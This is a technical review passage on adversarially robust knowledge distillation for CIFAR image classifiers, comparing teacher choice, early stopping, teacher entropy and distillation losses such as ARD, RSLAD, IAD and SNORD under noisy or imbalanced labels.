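A teacher can label the training images accurately and still produce a student with poor robust accuracy. The student's robustness also depends on whether the teacher was adversarially trained, when its training stopped, and how confident it is about images that the student cannot learn to classify under attack. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from experiments with correct labels and equal class sizes, and some of the resulting advice changes when labels are noisy or classes are imbalanced.

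### Standard and robust teachers

*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) compared teachers that differed only in how they were trained. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s. The student trained on attacked images, and its target blended the given label with the teacher's output on the attacked image. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

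| Teacher | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.22 / 46.99 | 56.91 / 19.67 |
| Standard | 86.28 / 44.63 | 62.09 / 19.56 |
| Robust, trained on a fast one-step attack | 83.80 / 47.05 | 58.38 / 23.44 |
| Robust, trained on 7-step PGD | 82.70 / 47.66 | 56.87 / 24.61 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard teacher raised the student's clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 2.4 points. The PGD-trained teacher raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Both teachers helped more on CIFAR-100, where many classes resemble each other, so the teacher's probabilities carry more information. Maroto and colleagues tuned the standard teacher's settings for clean accuracy and the robust teachers' settings for robust accuracy, which widens the contrast between them.

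Much of the robustness lost with a standard teacher comes from having it label attacked images, since an attack on the student can fool an undefended teacher too. Raising the teacher's share of the blended label from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.63% to 39.80%. Maroto and colleagues also tried RSLAD, in which the teacher labels only the unmodified image. With a standard teacher, the student reached 85.47% clean and 46.39% robust accuracy, the latter only 0.6 points lower than with no teacher. OAT's teacher also labels unmodified images, so it should avoid most of this loss.

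A compromise is to train the teacher against very small attacks. With all other settings equal, a teacher trained at a limit of 2/255 gave the student 86.25% clean and 46.13% robust accuracy. The student's robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with the standard teacher, and its clean accuracy was practically the same.

With noisy labels, a standard teacher is usually the better choice, although the comparison between standard and robust teachers used only correct labels. A robust teacher would need adversarial training on the wrong labels, which would misdirect its attacks and make it less able to correct those labels. Maroto and colleagues also estimate that 7-step PGD training takes eight times as much computation as standard training. A robust teacher makes more sense when most labels are correct, or when a public robust model already covers the same classes.

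### When to stop the teacher

Maroto and colleagues stopped the teacher's training at different epochs and trained a new student each time. As the teacher trained longer, the student's robust accuracy rose and then fell. Stopping early reduced the student's clean accuracy somewhat. With a maximum of 50 epochs, they chose to stop standard teachers at epoch 20 and PGD-trained teachers at epoch 30. They suggest that late in training a network mostly memorises individual images and becomes overconfident, and that a robust teacher may also begin to overfit.

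Lee and Chung, in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, isolated the effect of teacher overfitting by comparing two teachers from a single 200-epoch PGD training run. One was the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, usually from epochs 100 to 120, and the other was the final network. The earlier checkpoint reduced the student's robust overfitting, while the final one made it worse. Since both teachers had the same architecture and training method, the difference must come from the teacher's own overfitting.

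Strong data augmentation can remove the benefit of stopping the teacher early. In a test with a larger network, extra generated images and heavier augmentation, stopping the teacher at epoch 100 lowered the student's robust accuracy from 60.55% to 59.97%. Maroto and colleagues think the augmentation delays memorisation, so there is little for early stopping to prevent.

Noisy labels are a further reason to stop early, because a network tends to learn correct labels before it memorises wrong ones. Training a student for each candidate epoch would take a lot of compute. It takes less to save several checkpoints of the teacher and compare their labels on a relabelled sample, class by class. A checkpoint that is good overall may be too early for tail classes, which have few images to learn from.

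### Several teachers

Averaging the outputs of four teachers that differed only in their random starting weights slightly improved the CIFAR-10 student. The table cells again list clean and robust accuracy.

| Teachers' training | One teacher | Four teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.28 / 44.63 | 86.91 / 45.64 |
| One-step attack | 83.80 / 47.05 | 84.05 / 47.51 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.70 / 47.66 | 82.96 / 47.96 |

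The four PGD-trained teachers improved robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs. Four teachers trained on the one-step attack take about as much compute as one PGD-trained teacher. They produced a student with 1.4 points more clean accuracy and almost the same robust accuracy, so they are a better use of compute. Maroto and colleagues also mixed two standard and two robust teachers, and found that changing their relative weights moved the student smoothly between higher clean and higher robust accuracy.

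A likely reason the ensemble helps is that averaging makes the soft labels less certain where the teachers disagree. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. If one teacher gives "cat" 99% and another gives "dog" 99%, the average gives each about 50%. Greater robustness does not explain the benefit, because four PGD-trained networks together scored 52.74% under a 7-step PGD attack, compared with 53.56% for one.

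This protection is weaker when every teacher learns from the same wrong labels, because the teachers may make the same mistakes. Training them on different samples of the data, as Xu and colleagues did, removes some of the shared errors but not systematic ones, such as annotators usually labeling trucks as automobiles.

A more elaborate scheme adjusts each teacher's weight for every image. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, set these weights by comparing the teachers' logits with the student's. Their student trains only on unmodified images, and they tested it on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial training on harder data.

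### More robust teachers, less robust students

The most robust public model is often a poor choice of teacher. The table below combines results from two papers by Lee and Chung. Each teacher is a WideResNet (WRN), whose name gives its depth and width, and each student is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD. The late decline is the drop in the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD from its best epoch to its last.

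| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher's robust accuracy | Teacher's entropy on hard images | Student's robust accuracy | Student's late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 46 | 56.94 | 1.906 | 52.21 | 0.15 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 64.20 | 1.582 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 73.71 | 0.872 | 44.07 | 5.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 63.38 | 0.198 | 41.08 | 7.01 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. Students trained with the last two teachers did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.46%.

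Ranking teachers by their entropy on images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly also ranks their students correctly. Entropy measures how evenly a teacher spreads its probability over the classes. The gap in capacity between a large teacher and a small student, which earlier work blamed, does not fit these results, because the smallest teacher produced the worst student and one of the largest produced a good one.

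### The robustly unlearnable set

Lee and Chung identified these images by training 60 networks of the same architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They used each network from the epoch when its robust test accuracy was highest, and attacked all the training images with 10 steps of PGD. An image belongs to the robustly unlearnable set if all 60 networks misclassify it, and to the learnable set if all 60 classify it correctly.

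For ResNet-18, 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable. The unlearnable set grew to 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2 and shrank to 1,559 for WRN-34-10. When the attack was limited to 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable for ResNet-18. Whether an image is unlearnable therefore depends on the architecture and the attack, and an unlearnable image may be easy to classify without an attack.

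A network can still memorise such images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable set and then ran PGD training. The network eventually fitted nearly all of the shuffled labels under attack, and its robust test accuracy declined as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did far more damage.

This result means that correcting noisy labels matters a great deal for learnable images but gains little for unlearnable ones, because a confident label on an unlearnable image does similar harm whether it is right or wrong.

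### Why confident labels cause overfitting

Lee and Chung explain the effect with a simplified model with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input $X$ consists of several patches, one holding the signal and the others holding random noise. The signal is $\alpha y\mathbf{u}$ in a learnable example and $\alpha y\mathbf{v}$ in an unlearnable one, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength.

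The student is a two-layer network whose score simplifies to

$$f_S(X)=\sum_r\sum_p\langle \mathbf{w}_r,\mathbf{x}_p\rangle^3$$

where $\mathbf{x}_p$ is patch $p$ and $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the weight vector of filter $r$. All the weight vectors stay perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so the student cannot detect the signal in an unlearnable example. This stands in for the limited capacity of a small network.

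Both teachers are robust and confident on learnable examples. On unlearnable ones, the uncertain teacher gives each class a probability of one half, while the confident teacher can detect $\mathbf{v}$ and gives the correct class a probability near 1.

The difference shows up in the gradient of the student's loss. Let $s=y\,f_S(\tilde X)$ be the student's margin on the attacked input $\tilde X$, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. Then

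$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\sigma(s)-\sigma\big(y\,f_T(X)\big)$$

which is the student's probability for the correct class minus the teacher's. Training proceeds as follows.

1. The student starts near $s=0$, where it gives both classes a probability of one half. The learnable examples teach it the direction $\mathbf{u}$. Once it gives their correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient from each of them has shrunk to about −0.01.
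2. On an unlearnable example, the student still gives both classes about one half. The uncertain teacher does the same, so the gradient is near zero and nothing pushes the student to change.
3. With the confident teacher, the gradient on that example is about −0.5, some 50 times as large as on a learnable example. The student can reduce it only by fitting the noise patches, and it ends up memorising them.

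According to the theorem, the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ with high probability under either teacher. With the uncertain teacher, the student's responses to noise stay at their small initial size, and its robust error on new learnable examples tends to zero. With the confident teacher, the student memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable example, and its robust error on new learnable examples is at least about one half, no better than guessing. It fails even though these new examples all contain the signal it has learned, because an attacker can add the memorised noise pattern and outweigh that signal.

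When the data contains unlearnable examples, ordinary adversarial training on hard labels fails in the same way as training with the confident teacher, because a hard label also assigns all the probability to one class. Ordinary adversarial training succeeds when the data has no such examples.

The theorem requires the number of values per patch to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples, and it allows only a handful of unlearnable examples. It also assumes that the attack can change only the signal patch during training. Real networks meet none of these conditions, but the same pattern appeared when Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable. As that share grew, PGD training and distillation from a confident teacher overfitted more, while distillation from an uncertain teacher stayed stable.

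Ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 also shows the predicted mixture of learning and memorising. Between the best and last checkpoints, the network lost robustness on 10.2% of the test images. The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of those images correctly without an attack.

### The test over five distillation methods

Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students with five distillation methods and two teachers to check that the effect does not depend on one loss function. The low-entropy teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images and a robust accuracy of 66.10%, compared with 1.882 and 57.71% for the high-entropy teacher. The table gives the students' final accuracy under AutoAttack and their late decline under PGD.

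| Method | Low-entropy teacher: robust | Late decline | High-entropy teacher: robust | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 8.04 | 49.62 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49 | 7.62 | 48.66 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 7.42 | 49.86 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 8.03 | 52.08 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 5.06 | 52.73 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68 | 7.23 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. The worst result with the high-entropy teacher was almost 5 points above the best result with the low-entropy one. The high-entropy teacher also gave slightly higher average clean accuracy (85.10% vs. 84.33%).

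The two teachers differ in architecture and training as well as in entropy, so this test alone cannot show that entropy is the cause. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung came closer to showing this by mixing a growing share of the true label into the outputs of one uncertain teacher. Overfitting increased with that share, even though the labels became more accurate.

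### Selecting a teacher by its entropy

Training 60 networks to find the unlearnable set would be impractical. Lee and Chung propose a shortcut that needs only one.

1. **Train a reference network.** Use PGD training and the student's architecture, and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
2. **List its errors.** Attack every training image with 10 steps of PGD against the reference network, and list the images that it misclassifies.
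3. **Measure each candidate teacher.** Run the teacher on the attacked versions of the $n$ listed images and compute its average entropy,

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_{c}p_T(\tilde x_i)_c\,\log p_T(\tilde x_i)_c\Big)$$

where $p_T(\tilde x_i)_c$ is the teacher's probability for class $c$ on attacked image $i$.

4. **Choose the teacher with the highest average.**

With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 to 2.30. For example, a soft label that gives one class 46% and divides the rest equally has an entropy of 1.88. Across a large set of public CIFAR-10 models, the teacher's entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, whether the reference network used PGD training or TRADES. The teacher's robust accuracy did not predict a better student.

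High entropy alone does not make a good teacher, since an untrained network has almost the highest possible entropy and would teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung considered only teachers that were more robust than the student could become without distillation, so the entropy criterion ranks teachers that are already good. The criterion also matters less for small attacks. At a limit of 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable, four very different teachers produced students within 2 points of each other, compared with a spread of almost 14 points at 8/255.

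### Transferable attacks and sample weighting

In their earlier paper, Lee and Chung approached the same failure through transferability, meaning whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let $\delta_S$ be the change that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ the change that attacks the teacher. An image counts as transferable if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

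An image counts as transferable if the attack on the student moves the teacher's output at least as close to what it would be under an attack on the teacher itself as to the original output. If the attack doesn't change the teacher's output, the teacher remains confident and its soft label differs little from a hard one. In the table of four teachers, 98% and 68% of the images were transferable for the two that produced good students, compared with 20% and 15% for the other two.

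Low transferability also makes the student unstable. Lee and Chung trained pairs of students on separate halves of the data and compared their predictions under attack. The predictions differed most when the teacher was confident, which suggests that each student had memorised its own half.

Discarding the images that do not transfer is wasteful. After 90 epochs on all the data, one student continued with only the 4,839 transferable images. It reached 44.00% robust accuracy, nearly the 44.42% of a student that kept all 50,000, but its clean accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%. SAAD, the method that Lee and Chung propose, therefore keeps every image and weights its distillation loss by the teacher's entropy on the attacked version:

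$$L_{\text{SAAD}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(f_T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)\,L_{\text{AD}}(x_i)$$

where $L_{\text{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing method, here AdaAD with IGDM. Entropy stands in for transferability because it requires no separate attack on the teacher. Lee and Chung call this a heuristic, since the bound that motivates it can become empty for very confident teachers. A variant, SAAD-C, adds ordinary distillation on unmodified images and gives the most weight to those with low entropy. The table lists clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-18 students.

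| Teacher | IGDM | SAAD | SAAD-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, confident | 84.75 / 44.94 | 84.27 / 50.34 | 85.54 / 50.14 |
| WRN-28-10, confident | 85.67 / 44.76 | 83.69 / 50.35 | 86.39 / 49.72 |
| WRN-34-20, uncertain | 85.31 / 52.55 | 85.78 / 52.69 | – |

Weighting the samples recovered more than 5 points of robust accuracy with the confident teachers and changed little with the uncertain one. SAAD also averages the network's parameters from epoch 95 onwards, which can reduce overfitting, so the sample weights may not account for the whole gain. Even with weighting, students of the confident teachers stayed about 2 points below those of the uncertain teacher. Choosing a better teacher therefore helps more than weighting the samples, and SAAD is most useful when the teacher is fixed in advance.

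### Applying the entropy test to flawed data

With noisy labels, the reference network's list of errors mixes hard images with mislabelled ones. Lee and Chung trained ten ResNet-18 networks with PGD. Under attack, all ten misclassified the same 8,360 CIFAR-10 training images and all ten classified another 25,927 correctly, so any one network's list would hold between 8,360 and 24,073 images. If symmetric noise corrupted 20% of the labels, all 10,000 mislabelled images would be on the list and make up between 34% and 60% of it. This assumes that the reference network has not memorised any wrong labels and that the same images remain hard.

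The entropy criterion is misleading on mislabelled images. If a truck is mislabelled "automobile", relabelling requires a teacher that confidently predicts "truck". Such a teacher has low entropy, but so does one that has memorised the wrong label. The criterion would give both the same low score and would rank an uncertain teacher above them.

Applying the criterion only to images with verified labels fixes this problem. A random sample of 1,000 verified CIFAR-10 images would contain roughly 170 to 480 that the reference network misclassifies under attack, enough for a useful average. The remaining images, which the network classifies correctly, can be used to measure how often each teacher's label is right. A good teacher is accurate on these learnable images and uncertain on the hard ones that the network misclassifies.

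When classes are imbalanced, a tail image may be on the list because the network has seen too few similar images, not because the architecture cannot represent it. An uncertain soft label would then deprive the student of supervision it needs. If most of the listed images come from tail classes, high entropy may mean only that the teacher has not learned those classes, so it is worth comparing entropy and accuracy for each class.

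SAAD has a similar weakness. A teacher can be uncertain about an image because the attack has made it ambiguous, because its given label conflicts with those of similar images, or because its class is rare. SAAD would increase the weight of all these images, including those on which the teacher's output is least reliable. Lee and Chung tested it only with correct labels and robust teachers.

### Confidence for relabelling, uncertainty for distillation

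A teacher needs to be confident to correct labels but uncertain to prevent robust overfitting. In OAT, the student trains on the teacher's soft labels for every image, however uncertain they are. But OAT corrects a label in the teacher's own training data only when the teacher gives some class a probability of at least 0.8. With ten classes, such an output has an entropy of at most 0.94. The high-entropy teacher above had an average entropy of 1.88, so at most 31% of its outputs could have met the threshold. That average was measured on attacked images, and the same teacher may be more confident on unmodified ones.

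The two requirements conflict less than these figures suggest, because relabelling helps mainly on learnable images, while uncertainty is useful on unlearnable ones. In Lee and Chung's theory, the good teacher is fully confident about every learnable example.

Making a teacher less certain about everything is therefore a poor substitute. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing outsiders from copying a classifier through its outputs, measured the effect of raising the teacher's temperature. In ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, a temperature of 4 improved the student by 4.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the same temperature lowered the student's score by 1.0 point, and a temperature of 12 lowered it by 6.5. The difference persisted when the teacher's typical confidence was 0.42 on both datasets. Softening helps only if the probabilities the teacher assigns to less likely classes contain useful information,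 and they seem to contain less of it on CIFAR-10.

OAT relies on a constant learning rate to keep all its teacher's predictions less certain, and has no mechanism to make the teacher uncertain specifically about hard images. Keeping the teacher less certain agrees with the theory, but Li and colleagues report the benefit to the student as an observation, without accuracy figures for a teacher whose learning rate falls. A high learning rate also slows the memorisation of wrong labels, which would help the student even if uncertainty did not matter.

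On balanced CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, OAT's robust accuracy fell by only 1.7 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 8.1 points for PGD training. But on imbalanced data with correct labels, it fell by 4.9 points at a ratio of 10 and by 6.7 points at a ratio of 50. Li and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's inexact estimate of the class sizes, which OAT uses to adjust the student's logits. The teacher's overconfidence could also contribute. Oversampling repeats tail images so often that the teacher may become very confident about them, and these are the images the student finds hardest to learn. Measuring the teacher's entropy for each class would test this explanation.

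## Feeding the teacher's output into the student's training

A teacher's output can enter the student's training in four places: as the label used to generate the attack, as the target in the loss, as a weight that sets how much the student relies on the teacher for each image, and as internal features for the student to copy. These choices are separate, so a method that takes all its targets from the teacher is still harmed by wrong labels if it generates attacks with the annotator's labels.

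### The losses in one notation

ARD, the earliest of these methods, comes from *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019). RSLAD comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), and introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) from *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021). AKD is the label-blending method of Maroto and colleagues. SNORD comes from *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (Wu, Su and colleagues).

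Let $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ be the student's and the teacher's probabilities for an original image $x$, let $x'$ be the attacked image, and let $y$ be the given label, written as a vector with a 1 for the given class. Two functions measure how far a prediction $q$ is from a target $p$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i,\qquad D(p,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target, so the two losses give the student the same gradient when the target is fixed. The papers differ in the order of the two arguments, but here the target always comes first. The table leaves out temperatures.

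| Method | The attack raises | The student minimises | Where the given label remains | Image the teacher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(y,S(x'))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,S(x))+\alpha D(T(x),S(x'))$ | Attack, and loss if $\alpha<1$ | Original |
| RSLAD | $D(T(x),S(x'))$ | $(1-\alpha)D(T(x),S(x))+\alpha D(T(x),S(x'))$ | Nowhere | Original |
| AKD | $\mathrm{CE}(y,S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(\alpha T(x')+(1-\alpha)y,\;S(x'))$ | Attack and loss | Attacked |
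| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(y,S(x'))$ | $D(T(x),S(x'))+(1-w)D(S(x),S(x'))$ | Attack and weight $w$ | Original for the target, attacked for $w$ |
| SNORD | $D(S(x),S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,S(x))+\mu D(S(x),S(x'))$ | In the blend $\hat y$, for labelled images | Original, lightly augmented |
| OAT | $\mathrm{CE}(k,S_N(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(T(x),S_N(x'))$ + feature term | Only in the teacher's own training | Original |

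In OAT's row, $k$ is the teacher's top class, and $S_N$ is the student's output after logit adjustment with the teacher's class counts. SNORD's loss has the form of TRADES, which generates adversarial examples without using labels.

Goldblum and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in most of their ARD experiments, which removes the given label from the training loss. ARD still depends on that label, because the attack raises the cross-entropy for it. Someone who applies ARD to noisy data should therefore change the attack as well.

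In every row, the loss includes the student's output on the attacked image. Goldblum and colleagues showed why this matters by distilling on original images only. Under a 20-step PGD attack, a robust ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% accuracy and its smaller student had 38.21%. ARD raised the student's accuracy to 50.22%. A larger, more robust teacher scored 56.61%, but its student scored only 21.69% when distilled on original images. Students of a standard teacher scored 0%.

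### The label that aims the attack

For example, a picture of a dog might have the wrong label "cat". The teacher gives dog 0.7, cat 0.2 and everything else 0.1, and the student currently gives dog 0.5, cat 0.4 and everything else 0.1. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the student's logits is $S-p$, where $p$ is the label used in the attack. A positive entry below means the attacker tries to raise that class's logit.

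| Label used in the attack | Dog | Cat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given label, "cat" | +0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Teacher's top class, "dog" | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Teacher's soft label | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The given label makes the attack strengthen "dog", so the result is no longer adversarial. Both of the teacher's labels turn it round.

When the student is more confident than the teacher, attacking with a soft label can initially strengthen the teacher's top class. For example, if the teacher gives dog 0.7 and the student gives it 0.9, the gradient for "dog" is $0.9-0.7=+0.2$, and the attack begins by making the dog clearer. A hard label cannot have this effect, because it sets dog to 1 and the student's probability never exceeds 1. OAT avoids the problem by using the teacher's top class for the attack and the soft label for the training target. RSLAD uses the soft label for both, but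 it also trains the student to match the teacher on original images, which should keep the student from becoming much more confident than the teacher.

It is hard to say how much the attack label matters in practice, because the available comparisons used correct or mostly correct labels. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with ARD, and it reached 49.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's gave 50.35%, replacing only the loss gave 49.94%, and replacing both gave 51.49%. They conclude that the attack matters more than the loss. But under both of their PGD attacks, replacing only the loss gave higher accuracy than replacing only the attack, so the only clear result is that the two changes work best together.

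Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared TRADES training using its usual attack, which uses no label, with TRADES training using an attack that raises the cross-entropy for the label. With CIFAR-10's own labels, the label-based attack gave higher robust accuracy (52.76% against 51.91%). After they added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, the label-free attack did better (59.45% against 58.98%). Errors in the pseudo-labels could explain the reversal, but the gaps are small, and repeated runs of the baseline varied by about 0.25 points.

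The attack can also use the teacher. AdaAD searches for the image $x'$ that maximizes the disagreement $D(T(x'),S(x'))$ between teacher and student, then trains the student to reduce it. IGDM, usually run on top of AdaAD, adds a term that matches how the two models' outputs change between $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. Neither needs the given label, but the attack requires a backward pass through the teacher at every step, which is slow when the teacher is large. Lee and Chung replace the repeated passes with a linear approximation computed once per image, and report an attack step nearly four times as fast. However, their approximation corrects only the teacher's logit for the given class, so the attack depends on the annotator's label again. On noisy data, it would be safer to correct the logit for the teacher's top class.

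### Which image the teacher should see

Maroto and colleagues give the teacher the attacked image so that the student learns to match the teacher's outputs in the region the attack explores. This works only if the teacher can still classify the image. Zhu, Yao and colleagues measured a robust teacher's accuracy on images attacked using the student, and found that it fell steadily as the student trained. As the student became harder to fool, the attacks generated against it also became harder for the teacher, which had never trained on them.

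The original image is the better input for a standard teacher, as the loss of robustness with AKD's standard teacher showed. But if a picture of a dog is mislabelled "cat", an attack using that label pushes the picture towards "dog", and a teacher that sees the attacked version may become more certain of the right answer. That helps to correct the label, although the student is then training on an easy image. Once the attack uses the right class, the benefit disappears and a standard teacher is again likely to be fooled.

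### Mixing the given label back in

Maroto and colleagues include the given label in AKD's target to correct the teacher's mistakes. In their tests, the label's weight mattered most with a standard teacher. With a robust teacher, the student was most robust when the target gave most of the weight to the teacher's output and the small remainder to the label. These tests all used correct labels.

For the mislabelled dog, a weight of $\alpha$ on the teacher makes the target $0.7\alpha$ for "dog" and $0.2\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1-0.8\alpha$ for "cat". "Dog" becomes the top class only when $0.7\alpha>1-0.8\alpha$, or $\alpha>2/3$.

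| Weight on the teacher | Dog | Cat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Now suppose the picture really shows a cat and the teacher is wrong. The numbers are the same, and any weight below 2/3 gives the correct answer the highest probability. Mixing in the given labels therefore guards against the teacher's errors, but no single weight can do this without also bringing back label noise.

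As with the self-correcting labels of Yu and colleagues, the teacher overturns a label only if its lead is large enough for the weight:

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{1+g}$$

where $g$ is the teacher's lead for its own top class over the given one. Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, a weight of 0.5 or less never overturns anything. Maroto and colleagues used 0.5 for their standard teacher on CIFAR-10, so anyone who copies that setting to a noisy dataset keeps every wrong label on top.

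A fixed $\alpha$ thus acts as a confidence threshold, which can be set using the relabelled sample. The relevant images are those on which the teacher's top class differs from the given label. Sorting them by the teacher's lead shows the lead above which the teacher is right more often than the annotator. If that lead is 0.25, the matching $\alpha$ is $1/1.25=0.8$. The threshold may differ for tail classes, where the teacher is often less reliable.

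Some of the label error remains even above the threshold. At $\alpha=0.8$ the target still assigns "cat" a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.20 from the teacher alone. The excess falls on the same wrong class in every epoch, so the student can memorise it. Verified labels do not have this problem, so it makes sense to give them a large share of the blend and unverified labels little or none.

### Trusting the teacher image by image

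IAD adjusts the balance for each image. Zhu, Yao and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The teacher classifies both the original and the attacked image correctly. The student should trust it fully.
- The teacher is right about the original and wrong about the attacked image. The student should trust it partly, and partly follow its own output on the original.
- The teacher is wrong about the original too. The student should rely on its own output.

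One number stands in for the three cases, namely the teacher's probability for the given label on the attacked image, raised to a power:

$$w=T_y(x')^{\beta}$$

The method uses $\beta=0.1$, so $w$ falls slowly as the probability drops. A probability of 0.2 gives $w=0.85$, and 0.01 gives 0.63. The student's own output is unreliable early in training, so the method holds $w$ at 1 during a warm-up period (60 of 200 epochs for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10).

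The loss reduces the teacher's influence less than the three cases suggest. In the version built on ARD, the teacher's term keeps its full weight and the student's own term has weight $1-w$. The teacher's term therefore always has at least half of the total weight, even when $w$ is zero. Zi and colleagues list IAD with the teacher's term multiplied by $w$, which would remove the teacher's influence when $w$ is zero. Zhu, Yao and colleagues scale the teacher's term in a second version, built on a method with one robust and one standard teacher.

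IAD's gains over ARD are modest. With a robust ResNet-18 teacher, the first version of IAD reached 48.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.05% for ARD, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.09% compared with 83.13%. In Lee and Chung's tests with two very confident teachers, IAD and ARD scored within 0.2 points of each other. Lee and Chung's own method, SAAD, uses nearly the opposite weighting. It gives the most weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain under attack, while IAD relies on the teacher most where the teacher is confident.

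IAD has a more basic fault on noisy data, because it checks the teacher against the given label. If the annotator wrote "cat" and the teacher correctly predicts "dog", IAD treats the prediction as an error. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 on the attacked image. Then $w$ is 0.85, and some of the influence passes to the student's own output. A teacher that had memorised the wrong label and gave "cat" 0.98 would get $w=0.998$, so IAD gives the most weight to a teacher that repeats the annotator's mistake. The damage is slight with $\beta=0.1$ but would grow with a larger $\beta$.

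A simple fix is to measure $w$ against the teacher's top class on the original image. The weight would then reflect whether the teacher's prediction stays the same under attack, which is closer to what Zhu, Yao and colleagues wanted to know. The weight would no longer detect a teacher that is consistently wrong, so this fix would also need a check against verified labels.

### SNORD

SNORD starts from a small set of correct labels and a large set of unlabelled images. An existing semi-supervised algorithm, such as FixMatch, trains a standard teacher on both sets. The student then trains on blended labels:

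$$\hat y=\begin{cases}\alpha\,T(x)+(1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if } x \text{ is labelled}\\[2pt] \alpha\,T(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde y & \text{if } x \text{ is unlabelled}\end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a pseudo-label drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's top class would be the more usual choice. For the dog picture, $\tilde y$ is "dog" in 70% of draws, "cat" in 20% and another class in 10%. At $\alpha=0.5$, the target is one of these:

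| Draw | Chance | Dog | Cat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 70% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cat | 20% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Other | 10% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues present the blend as a way to sharpen the teacher's labels while allowing for its errors. The target is sharper than the teacher's output when the draw is "dog", but the other two draws give flatter targets with a wrong class on top. Averaged over draws, the target equals the teacher's soft label for any $\alpha$. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so if every batch uses a fresh draw, the average gradient is also the same as with the plain soft label. Sampling adds random variation from one epoch to the next. This variation may be useful in itself, since the changing label flips of NoiLIn are similar and reduced robust overfitting. Always taking the top class instead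 of sampling would raise "dog" to 0.85 in every epoch, but when the teacher's top class is wrong, it would raise that class in every epoch too.

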